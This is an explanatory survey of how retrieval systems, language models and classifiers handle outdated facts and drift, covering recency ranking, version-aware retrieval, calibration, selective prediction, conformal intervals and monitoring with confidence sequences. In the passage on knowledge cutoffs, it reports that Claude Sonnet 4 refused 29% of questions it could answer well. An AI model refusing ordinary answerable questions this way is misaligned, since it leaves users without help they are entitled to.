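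*Not All Memories Age the Same* (2026) applies this idea to medical records. In its example, a doctor asks about a patient's current status, and the records of the old and new cancer treatments both have a similarity score of 0.8 with the question. Each kind of fact goes out of date at its own rate, so age can lower a treatment record's ranking without affecting a genetic test result in the same way.

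The system must also recognise how often the answer to a question changes. *How often do Answers Change?* (Piryani, Mert and Jatowt, 2026) sorts 4,031 questions into 12 classes, from answers that change within an hour to answers that never change. For 1,121 of the questions, the class depends on the circumstances. For example, the leader of the Olympic medal table can change several times a day during the Games but does not change between them.

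When six open models chose a class without seeing examples, the most accurate picked the exact class 40% of the time, and another was within one class 76% of the time. An error of one class usually does little harm, since it might mean using a half-life of a few weeks instead of a month. But classifying a permanent fact as one that changes weekly causes the same error as in the boiling point example.

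### Re-rankers and the cost to stable facts

A re-ranker reads the question and the passage together, so it could in principle judge whether the date matters. *FRESCO* (An, Lee et al., 2026) tested how well 19 re-rankers do this. It used facts that had changed since 2020, such as a footballer's club, and Wikipedia passages from before and after each change. Every query asked for the current fact, either explicitly ("the most recent person to lead") or through the present tense. Each of the 7,316 queries had one correct passage and 50 wrong ones. Some of the wrong passages were outdated, and others came from the current article but did not contain the answer. The re-rankers received the date of the query and of every passage.

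The main measure was mean average precision, which with one correct passage per query is the average of 1/rank for that passage, multiplied by 100. A re-ranker that always put the correct passage second would score 50. The re-rankers scored between 24 and 66. Of the wrong passages they placed above the correct one, 84% to 98% were outdated.

That percentage depends partly on the mix of wrong passages. If 85% of the 50 wrong passages were outdated, a re-ranker that ignored dates would show about 85%. Higher figures are more informative. Qwen3-Reranker-8B scored highest on explicit queries, at 66.3, and 96% of the wrong passages it preferred were outdated. Its score fell to 58.5 when only the query's tense implied the need for current information.

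A language model can still answer wrongly when the correct passage is ranked second. The GPT-4o re-ranker put the correct passage in the top five for 99% of explicit queries, but its mean average precision was only 49.5. A language model given those five passages would usually get the current fact alongside outdated ones, which caused many errors in *HoH*.

An and colleagues then tried several ways to make Qwen3-Reranker-8B pay more attention to dates. They tested each on the changing facts and on Natural Questions, a standard question set in which recency rarely matters.

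| Method | Changing facts | Stable facts |
|---|---|---|
| Default instruction | 62.4 | 60.9 |
| TempRALM | 77.8 | 40.3 |
| MRAG | 78.4 | 59.2 |
| Further training on both kinds of fact | 76.3 | 61.5 |
| Tuned instruction 1 | 79.2 | 59.4 |
| Tuned instruction 2 | 77.7 | 61.0 |
| Tuned instruction 4 | 68.9 | 62.3 |

TempRALM adds a score for time to the score for relevance, much like the simple formula above. It raised the result on changing facts by 15 points and lowered it on stable facts by 21. The test may exaggerate the loss, because its stable questions and passages had randomly assigned dates. On real pages, a newer date might carry some useful information.

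Qwen3-Reranker-8B accepts a written instruction with each query, and the researchers avoided nearly all of the loss by tuning its wording. A language model examined the ranking errors that an instruction had caused, wrote a criticism and revised the instruction. It also merged pairs of instructions that did well on different kinds of fact. After each round, the researchers kept the instructions that no other instruction beat on both changing and stable facts. The second tuned instruction matched TempRALM on changing facts and matched the default on stable ones.

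MRAG, which combines separate modules for meaning and time, also lost little on stable facts, and further training slightly improved the result on them. A system can therefore use dates without losing as much on stable facts as TempRALM did. Tuned instructions are the easiest option for a team that cannot change the re-ranker. All of these results assume that the re-ranker receives accurate dates, which the web often does not provide.

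### Version-aware retrieval

Documents with numbered versions allow a stricter approach. Stuhlmann and colleagues built VersionRAG, which stores each document as an ordered series of versions and labels every passage with its document and version. A language model identifies which version a question concerns, and the search then considers only passages from that version, even if passages from other versions are more similar to the question.

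VersionRAG also compares each pair of neighbouring versions in advance and stores the differences as facts that it can retrieve later. Suppose a user asks when Python gained a certain option, which is described in the manual for version 3.13 but not in the one for 3.12. If neither manual contains a note such as "added in 3.13", a search of the manuals alone will find no sentence that answers the question, but VersionRAG can retrieve the difference it stored.

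The researchers tested the system on 869 questions about software documentation and 547 about five amended British Acts of Parliament. These are the results with GPT-5.4-mini as the language model:

| System | Software | Legislation |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary retrieval | 40.5% | 24.5% |
| VersionRAG without the record of changes | 87.4% | 70.4% |
| Full VersionRAG | 94.4% | 74.8% |

An earlier version of the paper reported 90% for VersionRAG and 58% for ordinary retrieval, the figures Xu quotes. The gap is wider in the newer version, but both tests contain far more questions about versions than ordinary users would ask, so VersionRAG would help less in daily use.

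Most of the benefit came from the version labels. A simpler system that only filtered passages by document and version, without VersionRAG's network of linked documents, reached 85.5% accuracy on software. A team could add such labels to an existing search system with fairly little effort. The record of changes mattered most for questions about changes that no document mentions, where removing it lowered accuracy from 86% to 59%.

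Xu proposes a softer alternative, a single score that combines similarity, age, validity intervals, trust in the source and links between documents. An expired passage scores lower but can still be retrieved. On a small set of invented company policies, this cut the share of outdated answers from 35.0% to 13.3%. A strict filter is safer when the version labels are reliable, but a penalty does less damage when a label is wrong.

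VersionRAG assumes that every document has a single line of versions. Software often has several lines at once, with security fixes going into both old and new ones. "The previous version" can then mean two things, and VersionRAG was not tested on such cases.

### Models that search the web

Systems that search the live web don't always use current pages well. *Benchmarking Real-Time Question Answering via Executable Code Workflows* (Zhou, Gao and colleagues, 2026) presents 320 questions in Chinese on topics such as the weather, finance and theatre programmes. Each question comes with a short program that fetches the correct answer from an authoritative website at the time of the test. Of the models tested with web search, which included GPT-5.2, Claude 4.5 and GLM-4.7, the best scored only about 46%, and many scored below 40%.

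Problems finding information caused 45% of the errors. In 20% of failures, the model relied on the short extracts in the search results without opening the page. Another common error was confusing a date on a page with today's date. For example, one question is about the average temperature over the past three days in the city that hosted a certain summit in 2025. A model has to look up the summit to identify the city, and may then report the weather for the days before the summit.

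Questions about recent events are easier when the answers are fixed. *LiveNewsBench* (Zhang, McKeown and Muresan, 2026) tested models on 200 questions about news from November and December 2025. GPT-5.2 answered 90% of them correctly with OpenAI's own search service and 74% with the researchers' own search program. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 40% with Anthropic's service and 82% with the researchers' program, so the search software can matter more than the choice of model.

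Without web access, no model in that study scored above 21.5%, so a high score shows that the search worked. High scores on older tests no longer show this reliably. Gemini 3 Pro answered 74% of the questions in FreshQA, a well-known test of current knowledge, without searching. *MERRIN* (2026), another test of models with web search, consists mostly of questions whose answers never change, so its overall score would be a poor measure of how a system handles outdated pages.

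The two tests also differ in language and subject, so the gap between 46% and 90% cannot be attributed to the difficulty of changing facts alone. Models released since then may do better on both tests. A team choosing a search system today would need to run such questions again, including some whose answers change between runs.

### When the newest source is old

Sometimes the best available page is old, and the recency score doesn't show this. If the two-year-old page from the earlier example is the only good match, it ranks first with a score of 0.826, which looks like a strong result. The system therefore needs to give the language model the page's date, and the answer needs to include it.

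A source's age matters more for some facts than for others. A ten-year-old source is fine for a boiling point, and the answer needs no caveat. A two-year-old source for a team's head coach has about an even chance of still being right. A suitable answer would be: "In December 2024 the coach was Maria Lind. I found nothing newer, and this may have changed." If the user is about to act on the answer, it should also name a place to check, such as the club's website.

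The absence of a newer document can be evidence that an older one is still current, but only if the collection is complete. For example, if an official database includes every amendment to a law, an old text with no later amendment is still in force. A general web search can't confirm this, because the search engine may not yet have stored the page announcing a change.

An incomplete archive can still support a less precise answer. Stuhlmann and colleagues removed all but 26% of the versions in their collection, then asked VersionRAG which version had introduced certain features. It named the exact version only 20% of the time, down from 82%, since most of those versions were no longer in the archive. But in 85% of cases it correctly named the two remaining versions that the change fell between. Learning that a feature arrived after version 3.9 and no later than 3.12, for example, gives a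 user a correct answer and a narrower range to search for the exact version.

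## Making confidence fall when accuracy falls

When an answer has a date beside it, users can see that the answer may no longer be correct. Most predictions instead come with a confidence score, which can stay high while the model's accuracy falls.

### Why confidence stays high

A fixed model computes its confidence from the input and the weights it learned before release. If the right answer changes but the input does not, the model gives the same answer with the same confidence.

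Unfamiliar inputs can even raise confidence. Suppose a model sets the log-odds of a disease at x − 3, where x is a blood test result that ranged from 1 to 5 in the training data. The highest probability it gave on that data was 88%. If a new machine reports in different units, so that a healthy patient's result comes out as 10, the model gives that patient a 99.9% probability of having the disease.

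Calibration before release prevents neither problem. Developers usually fit a correction, such as the straight line in log-odds described earlier, on held-out cases and apply it to every later prediction, but the correction reflects conditions when it was fitted. In the influenza example, a model calibrated when 5% of patients had the disease would still give a patient with fever and cough a 30% chance of having it after the true chance for such patients had risen to 67%.

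An old calibration correction can be worse than no correction. In *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty* (2026), standard corrections made language models' forecasts less well calibrated on 3,208 questions that resolved after August 2025. These questions also came from a different forecasting platform, so time may not be the only cause. Calibration also does not always worsen steadily. *How Much Fresh Data Should CTR Recalibration Use?* (2026) found no steady rise in calibration error over the first few days after training in models that predict ad clicks.

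### Language models past their cutoff

Some language models decline most questions about events after their cutoff, while others answer them anyway. *LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues, 2025) asked models 1,713 questions about news from 2021 to 2025 and told them to write "I don't know" if they did not know the answer. The benchmark estimated when each model's knowledge ended from the date when its answers became much worse.

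| Model | Measured end of knowledge | Refusals after that date |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | June 2024 | 99% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | December 2024 | 95% |
| Grok-4 | January 2025 | 77% |
| Gemma 3 27B | May 2024 | 46% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | September 2023 | 32% |
| Gemma 3 4B | January 2024 | 13% |

Caution also has a drawback, since Claude Sonnet 4 refused 29% of questions even from the period on which it was most accurate. Asking a model for its cutoff is no substitute for measuring it. When asked, GPT-OSS-120B gave September 2021, two years before the measured date, while OpenAI's stated cutoff is July 2024.

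Ordinary users rarely tell a model that it may decline to answer, and many of their questions contain no date. When the researchers asked Llama 3.1 70B whether a blood lead level of 15 µg/dL in factory workers called for action, it relied on higher American thresholds and did not mention that the EU had set a limit of 15 µg/dL in February 2024.

Models' stated confidence is also unreliable for facts from before the cutoff. In *LLMs Don't Know What They Know*, Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 2,226 dated facts about American share prices, interest rates and the economy. Models chose a value for each fact and, in the same answer, marked it as known or guessed. GPT-5 marked facts from before its cutoff as guesses far too often. It did so for 46% of them, yet picked the right value for 75% of those when asked separately. It marked every later fact as a guess, which was appropriate because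 it was right 33% of the time, against about 27% by chance.

Llama 3.3 70B had the opposite fault. Its accuracy fell to chance for dates after mid-2021, but its responses still indicated knowledge of dates up to early 2023. Pęzik and colleagues estimated that the same model's knowledge of news ended around October 2023. The model was probably trained on data reaching 2023 but learned few monthly figures from the last two years of that data, so no single cutoff date would describe its knowledge.

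Ordinary measures of uncertainty are little help in identifying which facts have changed. *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues, 2026) tested six open models on questions about coaches, owners, chairs and heads of government. Existing methods, which look for uncertain, inconsistent or incorrect answers, separated changed facts from unchanged ones with an AUROC of only 0.49 to 0.56. A linear classifier trained on the models' internal activations reached 0.80 to 0.93 on facts it had not seen.

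The activations can't contain news from after the cutoff, so the classifier probably picks up signs that a post was likely to change hands, such as a term of office near its end. In a simulation where only 20% of answers could be checked, the classifier found 63% of the outdated facts, compared with 49% for a baseline that used how often facts change. Only people with access to a model's internals can use this method, and it will miss a resignation that had no warning signs.

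*Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nel, 2025) tested five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, on 300 prediction-market questions about events after their training cutoffs. When the models stated more than 90% confidence, they were wrong 15% to 32% of the time. These rates are approximate because the prompt asked for the probability of "yes", which a model could have confused with confidence in its own answer.

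Newer models did better in *Leakage, Recall and the Limits of Temporal Holdouts* (2026), which had them forecast whether cancer trials would be completed. GPT-5.5, Claude and Gemini had Brier scores of 0.101 to 0.130, compared with 0.193 for always forecasting the average completion rate. The models slightly underestimated the chance of completion. But some of the outcomes may have leaked into their training data, which would make the forecasts look better than they were.

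A recent training cutoff does not by itself prevent overconfidence. *HALLMARK* (2026), a test of models that check citations, suggests that training a model to admit ignorance helps more.

### Answering only above a threshold

In selective prediction, a model answers only when its confidence reaches a threshold and passes other cases to a fallback. The idea goes back to work by Chow in 1957, according to *Leveraging Data to Say No* (2026). Two numbers describe the result, which *SHIFT-JEV* (2026) defines as follows:

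coverage = share of cases the model answers

selective risk = share of those answers that are wrong

Raising the confidence threshold lowers coverage and, if confidence ranks the cases well, also lowers selective risk. Suppose a clinic accepts at most 5% errors among the answers it uses. The clinic tests a model on 1,000 cases and sets the threshold at 85%. Later, drift changes the right answers for some patients without changing the inputs.

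| Confidence | Cases | Errors before drift | Errors after drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% or more | 400 | 8 | 36 |
| 85% to 95% | 200 | 20 | 48 |
| 70% to 85% | 200 | 44 | 66 |
| Below 70% | 200 | 80 | 90 |

Before the drift, the model answers 600 cases and gets 28 wrong, a selective risk of 4.7%. Afterwards it still answers 600 but gets 84 wrong, or 14%. Coverage stays at 60%, so the clinic can't detect the problem from its workload. Raising the threshold to 95% would still leave an error rate of 9%.

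To find this out, the clinic needs true outcomes for a random sample of the answered cases. *Drift-to-Action Controllers* (2026) uses this sample to compute an upper bound on selective risk that stays valid however often someone checks it. The method also sets a minimum coverage, because a system that answers almost nothing can appear safe.

A model may stay confident even when it is missing information. When *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (2026) gave Gemini a third of the usual video frames, the model's confidence changed only modestly. In such cases, a separate rule, like declining to answer whenever key inputs are missing, is safer than a confidence threshold.

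### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction replaces a single answer with a set of answers meant to contain the correct one at a chosen rate, such as 90% of the time. It works with any model and needs only past cases that the model was not trained on.

Suppose a hospital uses a model to predict how many days a patient will stay. The hospital collects 999 past cases, computes the size of the model's error in each, and sorts the errors from smallest to largest. If the 900th error is 2.5 days and the model predicts 6 days for a new patient, the conformal interval runs from 3.5 to 8.5 days.

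The guarantee depends on the new case being of the same kind as the old ones. Its error is then equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined ranking, so it has a 90% chance of being among the 900 smallest. For a diagnosis, the same method gives a list of possible diseases instead of a range.

The argument requires exchangeable data, meaning every ordering of the 1,000 cases is equally likely. Drift breaks this condition because the newest case is no longer interchangeable with the older ones. If the model's errors follow a bell curve centered on zero and drift doubles their spread, the 90% interval contains the truth about 59% of the time.

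When only the inputs have changed, one remedy is to give more weight to past cases that resemble current ones. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, point out that this weighting requires an accurate estimate of how much more common each kind of input has become. It also fails under concept drift, so they proposed adjusting the prediction intervals according to how often they have recently missed the true value.

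### Adaptive conformal inference

Their method keeps a working level, a(t), which it updates after each outcome:

a(t+1) = a(t) + g(a − err(t))

Here a is the target miss rate, g is the step size, and err(t) is 1 if the truth fell outside the set and 0 if it fell inside. The next set uses a(t+1) in place of a.

With a = 0.1 and g = 0.01, the working level starts at 0.100. A miss changes it by 0.01 × (0.1 − 1) = −0.009, to 0.091. The hospital then uses the 909th smallest error instead of the 900th, so the next interval is wider. A hit would have raised the level by 0.001, to 0.101, and the hospital would have used the 899th smallest error, making the interval narrower. Nine hits raise the level as much as one miss lowers it, which keeps the long-run miss rate near one in ten.

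The long-run guarantee holds for any kind of drift. If misses continue, the level eventually drops below zero (after 12 in a row, in this example), and the set then includes every possible value. The next outcome must be a hit, so the level rises again. A similar limit applies at the top, where the set becomes empty and the next outcome must be a miss. Because the level cannot run away in either direction, the total number of misses has to stay close to the target:

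|miss rate over T predictions − a| ≤ (max(a(1), 1 − a(1)) + g) / (gT)

In the example, the right-hand side is 0.91/(0.01T), or 91/T, so the miss rate is within 9.1 percentage points of the 10% target after 1,000 predictions and within 0.91 points after 10,000.

The bound limits how often the intervals miss, but it doesn't keep them useful, since an interval that covers every possible length of stay counts as a hit. *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (2026) recommends that a system abstain when its intervals become too wide to inform a decision.

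Gibbs and Candès tested the method on the daily volatility of 12 shares. Coverage over two-year windows stayed close to 90%, while the fixed method strayed far from that level on some shares, including the mortgage company Fannie Mae's during the 2008 crisis. They also predicted votes for Joe Biden in about 3,000 American counties in 2020, sorted by time zone to imitate the order of results on election night. The fixed intervals missed too often whenever results from a new time zone began to arrive, while the adaptive ones recovered. Coverage on the share data swung much more widely when the researchers stopped dividing each error by the predicted volatility.

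Coverage can be good on average but poor for one group. If intervals contain the truth for 94% of 900 younger patients and 54% of 100 older ones, overall coverage is exactly 90%. The hospital could keep a separate working level for each group, but the bound for each group then depends on how many cases that group has. For 100 patients, the bound of 91/T is 91 percentage points, which guarantees almost nothing.

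Averaging can hide a bad period in the same way. *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Delayed Feedback* (El Halabi and Brandt, 2026) therefore also reports the worst coverage error in any stretch of 100 or 250 predictions.

### When outcomes arrive late

The update depends on whether the last set contained the true outcome, and Gibbs and Candès left delayed outcomes as an open problem. El Halabi and Brandt analysed a version for a fixed delay. If outcomes take 30 steps to arrive, the method in effect runs 30 separate sequences in rotation. Each outcome adjusts the level used for its prediction, and the next prediction in the same sequence uses the adjusted level, so each sequence is updated with one outcome in 30.

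This makes the guarantee much weaker. With the same a and g, the bound grows from 91/T to 2,730/T. After 10,000 predictions, the miss rate could differ from the target by up to 27 percentage points, compared with 0.91 points when each outcome arrives before the next prediction. This is a worst case, and actual results can be far better.

The harm from a delay in observing outcomes depends on how long past errors remain informative. El Halabi and Brandt divide the delay by the memory of the errors, which is the time it takes for their correlation to fall to about 37%. A delay of 10 days is short if the memory is 100 days, because 90% of the correlation remains when the outcome arrives. If the memory is 2 days, less than 1% remains, and the outcome reflects conditions that have passed. In simulations, this ratio predicted performance well when successive errors resembled each other, but less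 well when only their size persisted or when conditions switched between distinct states.

Other variants deal with less regular delays. *Online Conformal Prediction for Non-Exchangeable Panel Data* (2026) extends a guarantee, only in theory, to outcomes that arrive up to a fixed number of rounds late or never arrive. *Online Conformal Prediction Methods for Sequential Loss Minimization* (2026) warns that delay can make the intervals overshoot. The model makes several predictions before a correction's effect is visible, so their misses trigger further corrections that may no longer be needed. The method limits this by averaging outcomes that arrive together into one update.

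None of these methods helps a hospital on the first day of a sudden change, because they respond only to observed misses. Checking the input can allow an earlier response.

### Rejecting unfamiliar malware

Transcend, a system from 2017, adapts statistics from conformal prediction to decide whether to trust a malware detector's answer. *Transcending Transcend* (Barbero, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2020) explains why the method works and presents a faster successor, Transcendent.

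Transcendent first scores how unusual a new app is for the class the detector has assigned to it. It then compares this score with those of known apps in the same class:

credibility = share of known apps in that class that are at least as unusual

If the detector labels an app harmless, but only 12 of 1,000 known harmless apps are at least as unusual, the app's credibility is 0.012. If the threshold for harmless apps is 0.05, the system quarantines the app for an analyst. Each class has its own threshold, chosen on labelled data before release.

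Barbero and colleagues trained the DREBIN detector on one year of Android apps and tested it on the following four. Without rejecting any predictions, the detector became worse than random guessing in under a year. Two of the three versions of Transcendent, which rejects predictions that appear unreliable, kept the F1 score of the accepted apps above 0.8 for two years. Over all four years, one version raised the area under time, a summary of performance across the test period, from 0.48 to 0.83. Rejecting predictions with thresholds on the detector's own probabilities raised it only from 0.46 to 0.53.

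For two versions, the detector had an F1 of zero on the rejected apps, which means it caught none of the malware among them. The researchers conclude that it would have misclassified every rejected app, but that does not follow. F1 does not count harmless apps that are labelled correctly, and some of the rejected apps may have been in that group.

Later systems define unfamiliarity differently. CADE measures an app's distance from the centre of each known class, and DREAM uses descriptions of an app's behaviour. DRMD, by McFadden, Foley and colleagues (2025), learns when to reject an app by being rewarded for rejecting those it would have misclassified and penalised for rejecting those it would have classified correctly.

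*On the Reliability and Stability of Selective Methods in Malware Classification Tasks* (Herzog, Eusebi and Cavallaro, 2025) later found that many such scores rank errors poorly. It tested ten detectors and four versions of Transcendent on 30 months of Android apps. The method with the highest F1 did not have the most reliable confidence at any labelling budget. For most detectors, abstaining lowered F1 on the remaining apps, which can happen when a detector rejects malware it had identified correctly and keeps its confident mistakes. Abstaining raised F1 for all four versions of Transcendent, which Cavallaro had helped to develop. CADE's errors clustered among apps close to the centres of known classes, the opposite of what its design assumes.

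The usual recalibration methods cannot repair a bad ranking of cases by confidence, because they leave the order unchanged. A distance measure also won't catch new malware that closely resembles old software. *FARM* (2026) left whole malware families out of training. Its detector flagged only 20% of one of them, vobfus, as new, because vobfus behaved like a related family in the training data.

### Where the rejected cases go

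A rejected case still needs a decision. The usual fallbacks fail in different ways.

| Fallback | Where it suits | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Human review | Errors are costly and rejections few | The queue outgrows the staff |
| Simpler rule | The decision cannot wait | The rule is crude and its cut-offs become outdated |
| Older model | A new release has a fault | Its training data are usually older still |
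| Refusal | The user can ask elsewhere | The user may have no other source |

The first limit on how many apps a model can reject is how many people can review. Barbero and colleagues set Transcendent to reject at most 15% of apps, about 20 a day in their dataset, and it actually rejected an average of 26. McFadden and colleagues cite an estimate that an average company can review 80 a day, well above that number. But they also cite an upper estimate of 10,000 new apps a day on Google's app store. Rejecting 15% of those would send reviewers 1,500 apps a day, almost 19 times what the average company can review.

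Drift worsens the reviewer shortage by increasing the number of unfamiliar cases. With a fixed threshold, the extra cases go into the review queue. Herzog and colleagues instead adjust the threshold every month to aim for a fixed number of rejections. This limits the reviewers' workload, but if errors become more common, more of them pass without review. A team has to decide in advance whether to let the queue grow or let more errors through. A second fallback for the overflow, such as holding an app back until someone has time to review it, avoids making that choice under pressure.

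Models can refuse questions without staff involvement, but language models don't always refuse the right ones. *Hallucinate Less by Thinking More* (2025) reports the *AbstentionBench* finding that reasoning ability made models worse at abstaining. The test includes questions with outdated premises. A stronger model may therefore need a separate rule that sends questions about recent events to a search system.

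Fallbacks can drift as well. Suppose that during a pandemic, a hospital replaces its sepsis model with a simple rule based on fever. If fever has become a poor sign of bacterial infection, the rule fails for the same reason as the model. Doctors whose experience predates the pandemic may make the same mistake. The hospital can detect this only by applying the fallback to a sample of ordinary cases and comparing its decisions with the outcomes, preferably before it has to depend on the fallback.

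## Monitoring when true outcomes arrive

When true outcomes arrive, a team can measure a model's error directly, whatever kind of drift caused it. *Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows* reports that the US Food and Drug Administration and European authorities urge monitoring but do not specify how to detect a loss of performance. A team therefore has to write its own monitoring plan, preferably before release, because anyone who decides how much error is acceptable after seeing the results can choose a limit that the model meets.

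For a model that predicts unplanned readmission within 30 days of leaving hospital, the plan might be:

1. Choose the error measure. The hospital counts the share of patients the model classifies wrongly.
2. Fix the baseline and the tolerance. The model misclassified 10% of 1,000 local patients before release, and the hospital will accept up to 5 points more.
3. Sample cases for labelling. Each month, staff look up the outcomes of 100 patients chosen at random.
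4. Test continuously, with a method that allows for repeated looks.
5. Name who acts on an alarm. A doctor and a data analyst investigate within two days, and the doctor may switch the model off.

The sample must be random because some outcomes are easier to find than others. If staff follow up only the patients the model flagged, they will never find the ones it missed. Staff also have to wait the full 30 days before counting a patient's outcome. A readmission is known on the day it happens, but a patient can be counted as not readmitted only after 30 days, so counting outcomes as they arrive would overstate the readmission rate.

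An alarm shows that error has risen but not why. A broken data feed, a mistake in the labels and a real change in the patients all need different responses. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (2026) therefore treats investigation and correction as parts of monitoring. It also recommends writing the plan as a versioned specification, so that people can later check which rule applied at a given time.

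### Why repeated ordinary tests mislead

An ordinary statistical test's false-alarm rate applies to a single look at the data. If a team runs a test with a 5% rate on each of 20 separate months of data, and the model's error has not changed, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%.

If the team instead retests all the data collected so far, the tests share data, so the chance of a false alarm rises more slowly. With a standard two-sided test, it reaches about 25% after 20 evenly spaced tests and keeps rising as long as the team keeps testing.

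Podkopaev and Ramdas (2022) demonstrated the problem with a simulation in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*. They generated 1,000 random sequences of zeros and ones with a true mean of 0.6, and recomputed an ordinary lower bound on the mean as each sequence grew. The bound was designed to be wrong 10% of the time, and it met that target at any single check. But the share of sequences in which it had been wrong at least once soon exceeded 10%.

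### Confidence sequences

A confidence sequence is a series of bounds, one for each look, that are all correct together with a stated probability. If R is the model's true error rate and L(t) is the lower bound after t cases, then

P(L(t) ≤ R at every t) ≥ 1 − δ

where δ is the accepted chance of a mistake. The bounds remain valid whenever someone stops, and for whatever reason, as *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) explains. A team can therefore check them every day, or look more often when something seems wrong.

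One way to construct such bounds is to imagine betting against the claim that the error rate is 10%. The balance starts at 1. Each wrong prediction multiplies it by 2.8, and each correct one multiplies it by 0.8. If the error rate is 10%, the game is fair, because 0.1 × 2.8 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 1. In that case, a theorem called Ville's inequality guarantees that the balance has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, however long the game lasts. Rejecting the 10% claim when the balance reaches 20 therefore carries a lifetime false-alarm rate of at most 5%. If the true error rate is 25%, the balance reaches 20 after about 40 cases on average. Repeating the bet against every possible error rate gives the lower bound, which is the lowest rate the bets have not yet ruled out.

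### An alarm for harmful drift

Podkopaev and Ramdas use confidence sequences to detect only harmful drift. Before release, they compute an upper bound U on the baseline error from a fixed set of labelled cases. After each new label or batch of labels, they update the lower bound L(t) on current error. The alarm sounds when

L(t) > U + tolerance

If error has stayed within the tolerance, a false alarm can happen only if one of the two bounds is wrong. Giving each bound a 2.5% chance of being wrong keeps the chance of ever raising a false alarm below 5%. The method makes no assumption about the kind of drift, but the error on a single case must have a known limit, as it does for misclassification and the Brier score.

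Uncertainty in the baseline makes the alarm less sensitive. In the readmission example, 100 errors in 1,000 cases give a baseline of 10%. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard formula for such bounds, adds 4.3 points at the 97.5% level, so U is 14.3%. With the 5-point tolerance, the alarm sounds only when the hospital can show that error exceeds 19.3%, nearly twice the baseline. With 10,000 baseline cases, the added margin would be 1.4 points.

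In one simulation, Podkopaev and Ramdas changed the mix of two overlapping classes and set a tolerance of 5 points. Alarms were more frequent and came earlier when the change was more harmful. The betting method needed the fewest cases, because its bounds tighten when errors vary little. That method assumes a constant error rate, so for gradual drift they used another type of confidence sequence, which bounds the average error since release. This sequence consistently detected a harmful change that developed in steps of 200 cases.

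They also tested image classifiers. With a tolerance of 10 points, a network trained on clean handwritten digits consistently set off the alarm when the digits were shifted sideways or up and down, but not when they were blurred or had a zigzag drawn over them. To a person, the shifted digits look the least damaged. In another test, a model produced sets of labels that were meant to include the right one 90% of the time. Of three levels of artificial fog, only the heaviest consistently lowered the share of sets containing the right label by more than the 5-point tolerance.

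Averaging error over all cases since release delays the detection of a change, and the delay grows with the model's age. Suppose error is 10% for the first 1,000 cases and then jumps to 30%. The average passes 15% after another 333 cases. If the jump comes after 10,000 cases, it takes 3,333 more cases, before allowing for statistical uncertainty. As a remedy, Podkopaev and Ramdas describe starting new tests at regular intervals and responding to the first alarm from any of them. If a hospital starts one test each month with a 1% false-alarm rate, and its baseline bound is correct, the average time to a false alarm is at least 100 months.

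*WATCH* (2025) argues that tracking error directly tends to detect harmful drift more slowly than conformal test martingales do. These martingales also work by betting, but they bet against the claim that new cases are interchangeable with old ones. Podkopaev and Ramdas had found that a version of this method responded similarly to slow drift whether or not it was harmful. *WATCH* uses a weighted version that adapts to mild covariate shift and helps to identify the cause of an alarm. A team that wants early warning of any unusual change may prefer the weighted version, while a team that has promised to keep error below a limit needs to test whether error has exceeded it.

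### How many labels a monitor needs

For a single look, Hoeffding's inequality gives the number of labels needed to bound the error rate to within a margin w:

n = ln(1/δ) / (2w²)

With 95% one-sided confidence and a margin of 2 points, this is ln(20)/(2 × 0.02²), or about 3,745 labels. Halving the margin quadruples the number of labels. The last column shows how many randomly chosen cases a team must label to reach the same precision for a subgroup that makes up 5% of cases.

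| Margin | Labels for one look | Labels in total for a 5% subgroup |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 150 | 3,000 |
| 5 points | 600 | 12,000 |
| 2 points | 3,745 | 74,900 |
| 1 point | 14,979 | 299,580 |

A hospital that labels 100 cases a month would need more than three years to reach a 2-point margin for all patients, and 62 years for the subgroup.

Hoeffding's inequality is conservative because it assumes the errors vary as much as possible. When the error rate is near 10%, an ordinary approximation needs only about 610 labels for the 2-point margin. Repeated looks increase the number of labels needed. One simple correction that Podkopaev and Ramdas tested gives the i-th look a fraction 6/(π²i²) of the false-alarm budget. With a 5% budget, the twelfth look gets only about 0.02 percentage points, and Hoeffding's inequality then requires about 10,580 labels. In their simulations, the betting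 method gave tighter bounds than this correction.

A small clinic can pool its data with other clinics that use the same model, or accept a wider tolerance. For a rare subgroup, it can label every case instead of a random sample. If there are still too few cases, no test can rule out a moderate rise in error, and staff may learn more by reviewing each serious mistake.

When true labels are limited, a second model can label extra cases. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026) do this in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, and use the true labels to correct the second model's bias. Suppose a language model judges 8% of a chatbot's unchecked answers to be wrong. On the answers that people checked, it judged 6% to be wrong, while the people found that 11% were. The estimated error rate for the unchecked answers is then 8 + (11 − 6) = 13%.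 If the language model is a poor judge, the estimate is noisier but still unbiased.

Adding unlabelled cases sped up detection modestly. The researchers monitored a small language model with one true label and 15 unlabelled cases per step, and made the questions harder from step 200. Average error passed the limit at step 280. The alarm came at about step 500 with the unlabelled cases and at about step 530 with the true labels alone. The default settings allowed a 25% chance of a false alarm, and a stricter limit on false alarms would delay both alarms.

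### ADWIN

ADWIN (adaptive windowing) is an older alternative that needs no fixed baseline. *Learning from time-changing data with adaptive windowing* (Bifet and Gavaldà, 2007) introduced it for people who do not know in advance how fast their data will change. ADWIN keeps a window of recent values, such as 1 for each wrong prediction and 0 for each correct one. At each step, it tries many splits of the window into an older and a newer part. If the averages of the two parts differ by more than a threshold, it signals a change and drops the older values. The window therefore grows while conditions are stable and shrinks after a change.

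In the basic version, the threshold for parts of n₀ and n₁ values, out of n in total, is

√[ (1/n₀ + 1/n₁) × ln(4n/δ) / 2 ]

With 500 values in each part and δ = 0.05, the averages must differ by 15 points. Versions that account for the variance can detect smaller differences when errors are rare.

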